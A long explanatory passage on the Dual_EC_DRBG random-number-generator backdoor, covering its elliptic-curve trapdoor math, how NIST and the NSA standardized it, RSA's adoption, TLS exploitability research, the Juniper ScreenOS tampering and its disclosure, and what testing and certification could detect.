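Suppose the device starts with $s_0 = 4$. Its next state is $s_1 = x(4P) = 3$, and its output is $r_1 = x(3Q) = x(9P) = 7$. The attacker sees only the 7. He puts $x = 7$ into the curve equation, gets $y^2 = 2$, and finds $y = 6$, because $36 = 2 \cdot 17 + 2$. He then multiplies (7,6) by 13. This point is $9P$, so the result is $117P$, which is the same as $3P = (10,6)$. (The attacker doesn't need to know that it is $9P$; he can do the multiplication with the addition rule.)

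The x-coordinate is 10, which matches the device's next state, $s_2 = x(3P) = 10$. The attacker computes $x(10Q) = x(30P) = x(11P) = 13$ and so predicts the output 13 before the device produces it. If he had picked the other root, $y = 11$, he would have reached (10,11), which gives the same state.

The holder of $d$ can predict only the output that follows the observed block. Recovering $s_1$ from $s_2$ would require solving a discrete logarithm even with $d$, so earlier output stays safe.

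### Why Q does not reveal who holds d

P-256 has a prime number of points, so for any two nonzero points $P$ and $Q$ there is exactly one suitable $d$ below that prime. The trapdoor secret therefore always exists, but whether anyone knows it is an open question.

A designer who wants to know $d$ picks a random number $e$, publishes $Q = eP$ and calculates $d$ as the inverse of $e$, just as 13 is the inverse of 3 in the toy case. An honest designer could pick a random point on the curve without learning its multiplier. Both methods are equally likely to produce any given point, so nobody can tell from $Q$ which one the designer used. Even an outsider who computed $d$ would not learn whether the designer had kept a copy. Checkoway and colleagues point out in their study of ScreenOS that a method of finding $d$ from the public points would break elliptic-curve cryptography in general.

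Someone who has $d$ can easily prove it by publishing $d$ or predicting some output. Proving that he does not have $d$ requires him to show how he made $Q$, since $Q$ alone is not proof.

There is a well-known way for a designer to show that he does not know $d$. He publishes an arbitrary string, runs it through a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length number, and uses the result as the x-coordinate of $Q$. If no point has that x-coordinate, he moves on to the next string by a published rule. Anyone can repeat the calculation. To cheat, he would have to choose $d$ first, which determines $Q$, and then find a string that hashes to the x-coordinate of $Q$. A good hash function makes this infeasible. Trying millions of strings would not help, because he would not know $d$ for any of the resulting points.

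$P$ needs the same care as $Q$, because anyone free to choose $P$ could pick $d$ and publish $P = dQ$, even if $Q$ was generated honestly. This is impossible if $P$ is fixed beforehand, as it is in Dual_EC, where $P$ is the curve's standard base point.

Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom described both the trapdoor and this remedy in a January 2005 patent application, two and a half years before Shumow and Ferguson's talk. They also sought to patent the deliberate use of the trapdoor to give law enforcement access to keys.

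Shumow and Ferguson suggested two other remedies: generating a fresh random $Q$ for each instance of the generator, or dropping about half of each output's bits instead of 16. Dropping that many bits would leave the holder of $d$ with roughly $2^{128}$ candidates to try.

### How Dual_EC became a standard

The title page of SP 800-90 listed John Kelsey of NIST as one of two authors but did not list the NSA people who had supplied Dual_EC. Kelsey's December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, describe how NIST and the NSA had worked together on random number standards, first in a banking standards committee whose drafts the public could not see and later at NIST.

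The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also included the generator in its 2005 standard. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, found that when ISO circulated a draft in 2003, most comments asked for small corrections, but the United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement. The replacement contained Dual_EC with the same $P$ and $Q$ that NIST later used.

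In October 2004, Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop that summer, to ask where $Q$ came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is $e$ in the notation used here, and $d$ can be computed from it immediately. Johnson added that $Q$ could also have been generated by a method like the one used for the curve's standard point, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had missed the significance at the time.

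In 2005 Ferguson raised the trapdoor with the banking committee. According to Kelsey, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that devices already using them should be able to pass federal validation. The agency thought it was reasonable to let other users generate their own points.

NIST could have published a new, verifiable $Q$ and kept the NSA's as an option. Instead it added an appendix that explained how to generate alternative points but advised against doing so. Another paragraph required the original points for certification under FIPS 140, the US and Canadian validation scheme for cryptographic products, so a vendor that generated its own points could not get its Dual_EC validated. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody ever generated points verifiably. Juniper chose its own $Q$ for ScreenOS but has not shown how.

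Meanwhile, academics found a more ordinary defect. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, reported in March 2006 that the output was more biased than the designers had acknowledged, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven University of Technology improved his attack in May. The output is biased because the generator drops too few bits. Any 30-byte output has 65,536 possible completions, of which about half are x-coordinates of points on the curve. The exact count varies between outputs, typically by about 128 in 32,768, or 0.4%. Outputs with more valid completions occur slightly more often, so an observer with enough output can distinguish it from true randomness.

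The detectable bias in Dual_EC's output does not expose anyone's keys in practice, but it undercut the claim that Dual_EC offered better assurance. Supporters had used that claim to justify a generator about a hundred times slower than the other three, even with every known optimization. Bernstein and colleagues observe that the obvious repair, releasing far fewer bits per step, would also have closed the trapdoor. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without fixing the bias.

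In March 2007 a revision made the generator easier to exploit. The standard lets a device mix additional input, such as the time, into the state before each request. Let $h$ be the hash of that input. In the 2006 version, the next state was $x((s_1 \oplus h)P)$, where $\oplus$ adds the bits without carrying. The attacker has $s_1 P$ but not $s_1$, so he cannot compute this state even if he guesses $h$. The revised generator updates its state once more at the end of each request, before mixing in new input. Its state is then $s_2 = x(s_1 P)$, which the attacker can calculate, so he only needs to guess $h$ to find the next state.

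The official reason for the revision was to protect earlier output if someone stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster change that would have done this without helping the attacker. The revision is suspicious, though its practical effect may have been small, since none of the attacks researchers later carried out on web encryption software depended on it.

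After Shumow and Ferguson's talk, Schneier brought the problem to a wide audience with a magazine essay, *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, in November 2007. NIST wrote to him that it was keeping the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would. The nature of the trapdoor made such evidence very unlikely to surface unless the holder of $d$ was careless.

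### The 2013 reports and the withdrawal

On 5 September 2013, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, the New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. It quoted an NSA description of getting the standard through the international body as "a challenge in finesse".

Most cryptographers had assumed that nobody used Dual_EC. According to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013), 66 of the 401 implementations of SP 800-90 generators on NIST's validation list included it, and six of those offered no other generator. A product could include Dual_EC without using it by default, but BSAFE, a widely used toolkit from the American company RSA Security, did use it by default, and other firms built their own products on BSAFE. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) records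 in an update of 19 September that RSA warned developers that month against using the default.

NIST also responded quickly once the story was published, issuing a bulletin in September 2013 that strongly recommended against using Dual_EC. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST released a draft standard without the generator on 21 April 2014 and the final revision on 24 June 2015. The generator had been in the standard for nine years, almost eight of them after the public explanation of how to exploit it.

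### RSA's $10 million contract

Menn (2013) reported in a December Reuters story, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA under which Dual_EC became the default generator in BSAFE. According to Computerworld's account of the story, the sum was more than a third of what the relevant RSA division had earned in the previous year, and RSA's adoption of Dual_EC helped the NSA persuade NIST to approve the algorithm.

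RSA's response, quoted in HotHardware's *RSA Categorically Denies $10 Million Secret Contract with NSA*, described the allegation as a "secret contract" to put "a known flawed random number generator" into BSAFE and categorically denied it. The blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy called this an artfully worded quasi-denial. The statement could be true even if RSA was paid, provided that the relationship was not secret or that RSA did not know of the flaw. RSA said it had been open about working with the NSA, and GeekWire reported that Reuters' sources said the agency had not told RSA about the weakness.

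RSA may well have been deceived when it made the deal. That is harder to say of the years after August 2007, when it kept the default even though any cryptographer on its staff could have read the slides. RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, explained in early 2014 that the market for its toolkits had increasingly narrowed to the federal government and its suppliers, and that using Dual_EC as the default let RSA meet certification requirements. This explains why RSA would offer a generator from SP 800-90, but not why it chose Dual_EC over the other three, which were all faster.

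### What it costs to use the trapdoor

To read someone's traffic, an attacker who knows $d$ also needs nearly a whole block of raw output, and the device must then use later output for something secret. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) tested whether real software met these conditions when running TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. It covered four libraries: the C and Java versions of BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel and OpenSSL.

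The researchers did not know the NSA's $d$, if it has one, so they replaced the constants in each library with a pair whose $d$ they had chosen. For BSAFE and SChannel, this meant reverse engineering the compiled programs. They then attacked recorded handshakes on a cluster of 16 processors, starting from the random values that a TLS server sends unencrypted.

| Library and situation | Useful consecutive bytes visible | Worst-case time |
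|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 31–60 | 2.4 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 28 | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, with earlier connections recorded | 28 | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, one connection only | about 30 | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number and counter known | 32 | 1.2 seconds |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number unknown | 32 | 83 minutes, doubling with each unknown bit of the counter |

Most of the differences come from accidents of programming. TLS includes 28 random bytes in the server's greeting, two short of a full block. Dual_EC always drops another two, so the attacker has to guess four bytes, which gives about $2^{31}$ valid candidates instead of $2^{15}$. With the C version of BSAFE, the attacker has to guess only the two dropped bytes, because the session number and the greeting come from one continuous run of output that always contains a complete block. OpenSSL mixes in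 the time, a process number and a counter, which could make the attack require a lot of computation.

A bug stopped OpenSSL from running with Dual_EC switched on, although its module had passed federal validation. Researchers had to fix the bug before they could attack OpenSSL, and they suspected that nobody had ever used that configuration.

Checkoway and colleagues estimated that the electricity for one attack typically costs between $0.00001 and $1. The attack is normally passive. In some configurations, decrypting one connection also revealed the server's long-term signing key, which would let an attacker impersonate the server later.

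These figures assume a target that uses Dual_EC, and the team found few on the open web. They contacted 8 million servers and found 386 with the marker that the Java version of BSAFE leaves in its connections. The scan would have missed versions without the marker and equipment that does not serve web pages.

A proposed addition to TLS called Extended Random would have supplied the missing bytes and reduced the computation needed for the attack by a factor of up to 65,536. Margaret Salter of the NSA co-wrote the 2008 version, which states that the Department of Defense had requested the addition on the grounds that the public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level. Bernstein and colleagues could find no attack that the longer values would prevent. The 2014 team found code for Extended Random in BSAFE, but it was switched off, and they had no evidence that RSA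 had ever shipped it in working form. *The strange story of "Extended Random"* describes how that evidence was later found in some old Canon printers.

### Did the NSA keep the number?

Shumow and Ferguson said on their slides that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a backdoor. Their mathematics proves that whoever chose $Q$ could have known $d$, but it cannot prove that the person did know it. The TLS experiments cannot prove this either, because they used different constants.

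If Johnson's email was right that $Q$ was the public half of a key pair, then someone at the NSA had, at least briefly, a number from which $d$ could be computed. Johnson was passing on what he had heard, and an honest designer could have destroyed the number afterwards, which would even be consistent with generating the points in a secure, classified way. But an honest designer would have done better to derive $Q$ from a hashed string, and it is hard to think of a good reason why the NSA forbade Johnson to discuss that option.

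The NSA's account comes mainly from Richard George, who was technical director of its defensive branch until 2011. In a talk in May 2014, he said that the agency had wanted Dual_EC for its own use and had expected nobody else to use something so ugly and slow. He also said that others were free to choose their own parameters. The certification rule contradicts his claim about parameters, and the contract with RSA, if it was as Reuters reported, is hard to reconcile with his claim that the NSA expected nobody else to use the generator.

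George also challenged critics to generate their own parameters and show that they could recover anything in real life, and claimed that no one had. The TLS team had published such a demonstration the month before.

His claim that the US government used Dual_EC itself may be true, but it is weak evidence against a trapdoor, because a NOBUS weakness of this kind doesn't endanger its owner's devices as long as the number stays secret.

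The most direct evidence is the classified memos, which the public knows from the newspapers' description. Together with the email, the payment and Extended Random, they make it very likely that the NSA kept $d$ and meant to use it. No public example exists of traffic that the agency decrypted this way, and nobody outside the agency has seen $d$.

### NIST's post-mortem

NIST's failure is better documented than the NSA's intentions. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, says that the generator should not have been in the standard in that form and that the drafters knew of the bias and the possible trapdoor while they were writing it. He gives four causes. NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it. The editing committee ignored or played down outside criticism. Dual_EC had a champion on the committee, who wanted existing products to comply.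 The records were so poor that NIST later had trouble reconstructing what happened.

A note by Kelsey in an early draft illustrates the first cause. Below a paragraph praising Dual_EC's security, he wrote, "I'm really blowing smoke here", and asked for someone who understood the attacks to step in. He had earlier suggested "one of the NSA guys" as a possible reviewer.

NIST now promises to name every co-author, identify contributions from the NSA, answer all public comments in public and require open analysis of any algorithm the agency proposes. Outside reviewers told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Kelsey thought new procedures might help but mostly would not be enough to stop another Dual_EC. He put more faith in independent expertise and in a change of culture in which NIST recognizes that standards bodies are targets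 for well-funded attackers, including insiders.

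## Who changed Juniper's code and what has been disclosed

Accounts of "the Juniper backdoor" often conflate three changes made to ScreenOS years apart. As far as anyone outside the company knows, Juniper's engineers made the first in 2008. One or more intruders made the other two.

| Change | First affected releases | Who gained from it |
|---|---|---|
| Juniper adds Dual_EC with its own Q and rewrites the surrounding code | 6.2.0 (October 2008) | Anyone who knew the d matching Juniper's Q |
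| An intruder replaces Q | 6.3.0r12 (August 2012) and 6.2.0r15 (September 2012) | Anyone who knew the d matching the new Q |
| An intruder adds a fixed administrator password | 6.3.0r17 (sources disagree on the date) | Anyone who knew the password and could reach the device's login |

### The replacement of Q in 2012

Checkoway and colleagues compared the altered releases with Juniper's later patches and found that the intruder had replaced only two values in 2012, the x-coordinate of Q and the expected result of the generator's known-answer test. In that test, the device runs the generator on a fixed input and compares the output with a stored value. Changing Q changes the output, so the test would have failed if the intruder had left the stored value alone.

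The 19-point toy curve shows what the swap did. Suppose Juniper's Q is $3P$, whose trapdoor secret is 13, and the intruder replaces it with $5P = (9,16)$. The new secret is 4, because $4 \cdot 5 = 20 = 19 + 1$. A device in state 3 used to output 7 and now outputs $x(15P) = 3$. Its next state is still 10, because that depends on the current state and $P$, not on $Q$. The intruder sees the output 3, finds the point (3,1) and multiplies it by 4 to get (10,11), whose x-coordinate is the device's next state. Someone with the old secret multiplies the same point by 13, gets (9,1) and predicts later outputs incorrectly.

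This transfer of access took effect on each device when its owner installed an altered release. Devices running older software still used the old Q, so the intruder's number was useless against them and any recordings of their traffic.

The new Q does not prove that the intruder knew the matching d. He could have picked a random point, which would have locked out the previous holder and let nobody in. But that would be an odd use of such valuable access, and the researchers reasonably presume that he chose a point he could exploit.

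### The administrator password

In the second intrusion, someone added a fixed password that gave full administrator rights to anyone logging in remotely over SSH or Telnet, whatever username they entered. Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015) describes how the security firm found the password by comparing an affected release with a version that Juniper had rebuilt without the backdoor. The affected release contained an extra string comparison. The password looked like one of the many debugging messages in the code, presumably so that a programmer would overlook it. An employee of the Dutch firm Fox-IT said his team had found it in six hours.

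Rapid7 also did a quick search and found about 26,000 NetScreen firewalls (the product line that ran ScreenOS) with SSH open to the internet. SecurityWeek reported that a later scan by the consultant Julio Cesar Fort found more than 51,000 internet-facing NetScreen devices. Both totals would have included many devices running releases without the backdoor password.

Juniper's first advisory listed the same affected releases for both problems. Rapid7 searched several of the older ones for the password and did not find it. On 20 December Juniper corrected the list, saying that the password was only in 6.3.0r17 through 6.3.0r20, while the VPN problem affected 6.2.0r15 through 6.2.0r18 and 6.3.0r12 through 6.3.0r20.

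It is less clear when the intruder added it. Checkoway and colleagues date 6.3.0r17 to April 2013, but warn that the dates in the files, in the release notes and on Juniper's website never match exactly. Rapid7 put the change in late 2013, and later press accounts put it in 2014. Positive Technologies' *PT-2014-5520* (2014) lists 6.3.0r17 as the fix for a different flaw that became public in June 2014. That slightly favors a later date, though vendors sometimes fix a flaw long before anyone publishes it.

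Logging in with the password left a trace, which an intruder could delete from the device but not from a separate log server. Attackers tried the password on decoy machines soon after the announcement. NVD's *CVE-2015-7755* records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 October 2025. The listing is official evidence that somebody has used the password, but not that the original intruder did, because the password had been public for almost ten years by then.

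### An assurance that was already false

Juniper could have found the problem two years earlier. In October 2013, after the Snowden reports had drawn attention to Dual_EC, it published a support article about the generator's use in ScreenOS. It said customers need not worry because ScreenOS used "self-generated basis points" instead of NIST's and passed Dual_EC's output through a second generator before using it.

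Both statements were wrong. ScreenOS had been shipping with the intruder's Q for more than a year, and a programming error from 2008 normally kept the second generator from running. Juniper may well have believed what it wrote, since it had apparently not noticed the new Q and the error was hard to see in the code. But it was answering a specific public warning about this generator, and comparing the Q in its current release with the one its engineers had chosen would have exposed the intrusion.

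### The December 2015 bulletin and the first fix

Juniper disclosed the tampering on 17 December 2015. In *Important Announcement about ScreenOS*, the company's chief information officer, Worrall (2015), wrote that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" and urged customers to install the patches "with the highest priority". The public catalog of vulnerabilities lists the password problem as CVE-2015-7755 and the VPN decryption problem as CVE-2015-7756.

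He added that Juniper had received no reports of anyone exploiting them. But someone could have exploited the VPN problem without being detected, since passive decryption leaves no trace.

Juniper did not explain how the decryption worked, so outsiders compared the patched and unpatched software. Within days they had traced the decryption to Q. They also found that the patch only restored the old Q. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who worked with Checkoway on the later study, explained this on his blog, Cryptography Engineering.

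The patch shut out the intruder, but it also restored access for anyone who might hold the d that matched Juniper's original Q. Checkoway and colleagues point out that Juniper knew by then that Dual_EC was exploitable in ScreenOS. The company promised to remove the generator in January 2016, only after the press had covered their results. On 7 April, US-CERT's *Juniper Releases Update for ScreenOS* (2016) announced release 6.3.0r22, which addressed the old encryption methods. Customers who had followed Juniper's advice in December had therefore run the original Q for almost four months.

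### The questions from Congress

In January 2016 a House committee opened an inquiry. Representative Will Hurd, a former CIA officer who led its technology subcommittee, first wanted to know whether the intruders had compromised government agencies. According to the Reuters story *Congress to probe Juniper 'back door'* in Lincoln Daily News, he also planned to investigate the origins of the breach, and he thought that if a backdoor had been added at an agency's request, that should change the debate about such access. The committee held a hearing, but Checkoway and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Juniper had still failed or refused to provide further details.

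Senator Ron Wyden and 15 other members of Congress tried again on 10 June 2020. Their letter, which cyberwar.nl (2020) reproduces, contained eight questions. The members asked who had generated Juniper's Q and how, who had approved the 2008 changes, and whether the company had investigated its decision to lengthen the nonces from 20 to 32 bytes, which exposed more of Dual_EC's output. They also asked why Juniper had left Dual_EC out of its application for the FIPS 140 certificate it received in August 2009, although it had listed other approved algorithms.

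Juniper Networks (2020) replied on 17 July in a letter signed by its general counsel. This is the fullest account the company has published of the intrusion:

- Juniper believed that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" was responsible.
- The attacker had entered a proprietary network and could read and change the ScreenOS source code, bypassing the measures that protected its integrity.
- Juniper had hired an outside forensics firm and reported the attack to the FBI.

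The letter leaves most of the eight questions unanswered. Juniper did not explain where Q came from, why it had lengthened the nonces or who had approved the changes. It wrote that it relied heavily on NIST's standards, including for Dual_EC. That may explain why Juniper considered the algorithm acceptable, but not why it replaced NIST's Q with its own.

Juniper also maintained that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by Dual_EC. In CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*, Green said this was technically true, since the attackers had not used the algorithm to break into Juniper. But once inside, they used it to make customers' traffic readable.

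### The missing NSA report

The NSA has disclosed even less. In an unclassified briefing in 2018, senior officials told Wyden's staff that the agency had written a "lessons learned" report about Dual_EC. Wyden's office asked for it repeatedly, but in October 2020 his spokesman, Keith Chu, told Reuters that the NSA "now asserts that it cannot locate this document". The agency declined to comment, so Wyden's office is the only public source for both claims.

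The same story, *Spy agency ducks questions about 'back doors' in tech products* (Menn, 2020), describes what the NSA may have learned. Three former senior intelligence officials, speaking anonymously, said the agency must now weigh the possible fallout before it seeks a backdoor and arrange for some kind of warning if an adversary discovers and manipulates one. The NSA would not give details of its rules.

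In January 2021 Wyden and nine colleagues wrote to the NSA to ask whether it had known of a backdoor when it submitted Dual_EC to NIST. They also asked whether it had requested that Juniper use the algorithm, the nonstandard P and Q values, or Extended Random, a proposed TLS addition that would have made Dual_EC easier to exploit. Rep. Stephen Lynch's office published the questions. The answers were due by 26 February, according to SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Ask NSA About Its Role in Juniper Backdoor Discovered in 2015*. That September Wyden said the NSA had refused to answer his questions about its role.

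### Who asked for Dual_EC

Juniper has attributed its choice of Dual_EC to a customer at least twice, though never in a detailed public statement. In a 2016 message that Reuters later saw, it told the security researcher Andy Isaacson that the generator was part of a "customer requirement". The lawmakers' letter of January 2021 quotes Juniper as confirming that it had added Dual_EC "at the request of a customer". The company would not identify the customer or confirm whether it was a US government agency.

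Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) identified the customer as the Department of Defense. Pentagon officials visited Juniper at least once a year to review planned upgrades with NetScreen's senior engineering managers. Bloomberg reported that by 2008 the officials had told Juniper that NetScreen needed Dual_EC to qualify for certain military and intelligence contracts. Some engineers were worried because they knew about the suspected backdoor, but Juniper agreed in order to keep a large customer.

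The sources were a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees, all anonymous. They had either taken part in the meetings or been briefed about them, so some of the account may be secondhand. The Pentagon declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper. Still, the account fits what Juniper had already said about a customer, and few other buyers seem likely to have insisted on a slow generator that cryptographers distrusted.

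Juniper's use of its own Q is hard to square with the idea that the Pentagon simply wanted a federally approved algorithm, because it ruled out FIPS 140 validation. Perhaps the contracts required only that Dual_EC be present, or perhaps the customer also had a say in the choice of Q. Bloomberg's article does not settle this.

### The attribution to China

No US agency had publicly blamed anyone for the intrusion by January 2021, according to CyberScoop. Juniper has gone as far as an unnamed nation-state. The claim that it was China comes from anonymous sources:

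- Two people familiar with the case told Reuters in 2020 that investigators had concluded the Chinese government was responsible. They would not describe the evidence.
- One person familiar with the investigation told CyberScoop in January 2021 that the attackers' methods pointed to Chinese-sponsored hackers.
- Two people involved in Juniper's investigation told Bloomberg that it had identified APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Bloomberg also reviewed an internal document setting out the findings.

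These reports may share sources. The document makes Bloomberg's account the strongest, but outsiders can't check it. China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that it opposed all cyberattacks and objected to attribution without conclusive evidence.

Bloomberg's sources also explained how Juniper had missed the tampering. In 2012 the company discovered that hackers had stolen a file containing the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. It did not realize that the hackers soon returned, reached the server where Juniper prepared new releases and changed Q. Juniper detected another intrusion in 2014, when, according to the sources, the same group added the password. Each time, Juniper's investigators concluded that the hackers were after trade secrets, so the company played down the importance of both breaches when it reported them to the FBI and the Defense Department.

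This would mean that the same group made both unauthorized changes. Checkoway and colleagues, who had only the firmware to examine, had described the two as apparently unrelated. The password would at least have complemented the new Q, since it let an intruder log in to a device whose traffic they could not record.

In December 2015 the press also quoted unnamed US officials who did not believe American intelligence was responsible for the newly announced backdoor. OODA Loop's *Researchers Solve Juniper Backdoor Mystery; Signs Point to NSA* repeats their view. Even if the officials were right, that is little evidence of who shaped the 2008 release.

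### How to explain the 2008 release

The customer requirement is the best-supported explanation for why ScreenOS included Dual_EC, but it does not explain why Dual_EC's raw output reached the network. That happened because the 2008 release also bypassed the second generator and sent nonces long enough to expose almost a full block.

Poor engineering could account for both the bypass and the longer nonces. The bypass came from a loop counter that two routines shared, an ordinary programming mistake. The routine that ran Dual_EC left the counter at its final value, so the loop that should have run the second generator ended before its first pass. The nonces grew from 20 to 32 bytes, but the rewritten generator also produced 32 bytes of output at a time instead of 20, and a programmer may have lengthened the nonces to match. Engineers who distrusted the NSA's Q could even have given Juniper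 its own as a precaution. If so, they failed to generate it in a way that others could verify.

The case for deliberate enabling rests on the combination and timing of the changes. Dual_EC, the bypass and the longer nonces were each necessary for the attack, and all three arrived in the same release, a year after Shumow and Ferguson's public warning. Green could not see what Dual_EC added to security, since a sound second generator was supposed to process its output anyway. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute called the NSA the more logical suspect for the 2008 changes in *Juniper Networks will drop code tied to National Security Agency*, a January 2016 Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News. The alternative was an outside adversary working through a Juniper employee, but Juniper had not advertised its use of Dual_EC.

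The coincidence is suspicious, but less so than if the three changes had been independent, because Juniper was rewriting the whole random number system and related changes naturally ship together. According to a leaked 2011 document cited by Bloomberg, Britain's GCHQ had developed secret exploits against at least 13 models of NetScreen firewall, with the NSA's knowledge. This adds a little to the suspicion because it shows that the agencies wanted access to these devices, but it doesn't show that either of them influenced the code.

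More than one explanation could be true. A Pentagon official might have asked for Dual_EC in good faith because it was a federal standard, while the NSA hoped to exploit it and a Juniper programmer made an honest mistake. Or the customer might have specified more than the algorithm. The available evidence makes it likely that the customer required Dual_EC, but doesn't establish how the bypass originated.

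Juniper's records could probably narrow down the explanations. Checkoway and colleagues suggest checking its version-control system, bug tracker and internal email. An accident would become much more plausible if one programmer introduced the shared counter for an unrelated reason and another lengthened the nonces months later. A customer document that specified 32-byte nonces or supplied a value for Q would be strong evidence against an accident. If Juniper could produce a text string that hashes to its original Q, that would largely remove suspicion from the constant, though not from the rest of the code.

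Juniper told Congress in 2020 that it had never investigated why it installed Dual_EC, Menn reported. It also said that nobody involved in the decision still worked there.

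## What tests, certification and code review can detect

Most buyers of encryption equipment rely on statistical tests of its output and certificates from accredited laboratories instead of analyzing it themselves. Buyers who are important enough to the vendor can also inspect the source code. Crypto AG's rigged machines and the altered ScreenOS releases would have passed most of these checks.

### Statistical tests of the output

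A statistical test checks a long stretch of output for patterns that random data would not have. The owner of an H-460 could easily have run one on the keystream from a long message he already knew, but he would probably have learned little. The output in the earlier majority example has about as many ones as zeros and takes a very long time to repeat. Nobody can measure how often it agrees with a single register without knowing how that register is wired.

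Dual_EC's output has a slight bias, which Gjøsteen reported in 2006. A tester can look for it by counting the points on the curve that could produce each 30-byte block. Each valid x-coordinate belongs to two points, so a random block has 65,536 such points on average, with a standard deviation of 256. Dual_EC produces each block with a probability proportional to its count, which in theory raises the average by the variance divided by the mean, $256^2/65{,}536$, or exactly one point.

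Checkoway and colleagues measured the effect on 2 million blocks of Dual_EC output and 2 million blocks of random data. The average was 65,536.78 for Dual_EC and 65,536.02 for random data, with a standard deviation of about 256 for both. Each average is uncertain by about 0.18, so the results fit the theory.

A shift of one point is hard to see when single blocks vary by 256. The average of $n$ blocks is uncertain by $256/\sqrt{n}$. With one nonce from each of 65,536 connections, the uncertainty is still as large as the shift. Reducing it to a third of the shift takes about 590,000 connections, which a gateway that sets up one connection a minute would need more than 13 months to supply. The researchers estimated that tens or hundreds of thousands of connections would be required. A laboratory with direct access to the generator could collect the blocks much faster, but it would have to suspect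 Dual_EC already, because general-purpose tests do not count points on an elliptic curve.

An accidental bug made ScreenOS much easier to recognize. To turn Dual_EC's output from a number into bytes, ScreenOS used an OpenSSL function that leaves out leading zeros, and Juniper's code did not put them back. Each 32-byte nonce consisted of 30 bytes from one output and two from the next, so its first and thirty-first bytes were never zero. In a random nonce, each of these bytes is zero once in 256 times. The probability that $n$ random nonces show no zero in either position is

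$$\left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{2n},$$

which is about 46% for 100 nonces, 2% for 500 and 0.04% for 1,000. A draft of the researchers' paper states this the wrong way round. It gives one minus this value as the probability that the nonces are random, which would make randomness look more certain the longer no zero appeared. A single zero in either position is enough to rule out ScreenOS's version of Dual_EC.

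Both signs identify the generator but not who holds $d$. The bias comes from the truncation and the missing zeros come from the conversion to bytes, so neither depends on who chose Q. A customer could have used these signs to refute the claim in Juniper's October 2013 support article that a second generator processed Dual_EC's output, because the second generator's output would have shown neither. A few hundred nonces from a test device would have been enough to cast doubt on the claim, but there is no public record of a customer trying this.

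Output tests work better against faults that leave only a few possible results. Debian's faulty OpenSSL could produce so few key pairs that anyone who collected keys from about 213 affected machines had an even chance of finding two the same. But Checkoway and colleagues consider the output of the altered ScreenOS releases cryptographically indistinguishable from that of earlier ones, so Juniper and its customers could not have detected the intruder's new Q by measuring the output.

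### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test catches programming errors and faulty hardware, because either will usually make the output differ from the expected value. It does not catch a bad algorithm that the device runs correctly, such as Crypto AG's rigged ciphers. Those designs were also secret, so only the company could have supplied the expected answers.

ScreenOS stored the expected answer for its known-answer test in the same source code as Q, a constant in the Dual EC random number generator, and the intruder changed both. Test values for NIST's Q would not have revealed the change, because Juniper used its own Q. But if a customer or laboratory had kept Juniper's expected answer from 2008, the generator's output would have stopped matching it in 2012. A known-answer test can reveal tampering if someone outside the vendor's network keeps the answer.

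### FIPS 140 certification

ScreenOS had FIPS 140 certification with X9.31, the second generator, as its source of random numbers. Because of the shared loop counter, X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. The accredited laboratory that evaluated ScreenOS missed this, much as validation had missed the bug in OpenSSL's Dual_EC module. X9.31 presumably gave the right answers when the laboratory tested it on its own, but such a test does not show whether the rest of the software uses it. ScreenOS also had a FIPS check for duplicate output from X9.31, but the decompiled code shows that this check was inside the loop that the bug skipped.

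Checkoway and colleagues suggest that coverage analysis might have caught the fault in ScreenOS. A coverage tool records which lines of code execute while the device operates normally, and it would have shown that the line calling X9.31 never ran. They also propose tracking every memory buffer that holds random numbers and requiring its contents to come from a suitable function, such as a block cipher or a hash. Dual_EC's raw output would have broken that rule regardless of who held $d$. Both checks would work equally well against sabotage and honest mistakes, so a laboratory could report a failure without accusing the vendor of anything.

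The researchers also note that FIPS guidelines sometimes require global state, meaning variables that many parts of a program share. The faulty loop counter was such a variable. The guidelines make this sort of code harder to check, though it would be unfair to blame them for the bug.

Certification has since changed, but not in a way that clearly addresses this fault. FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019. It refers to international standards for its requirements and test methods, and according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* it brings "few major technical requirement changes". NIST stopped accepting new FIPS 140-2 submissions in April 2022 and scheduled the remaining certificates to move to its historical list on 21 or 22 September 2026. Agencies may still buy and use products with those certificates for existing systems.

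NIST also separately validates entropy sources, the physical noise from which a generator gets its starting state. This check helps against failures like Debian's, in which too little randomness goes into the generator. It would not have helped with ScreenOS, where the holder of $d$ could recover the generator's state from its output however unpredictable the starting state was.

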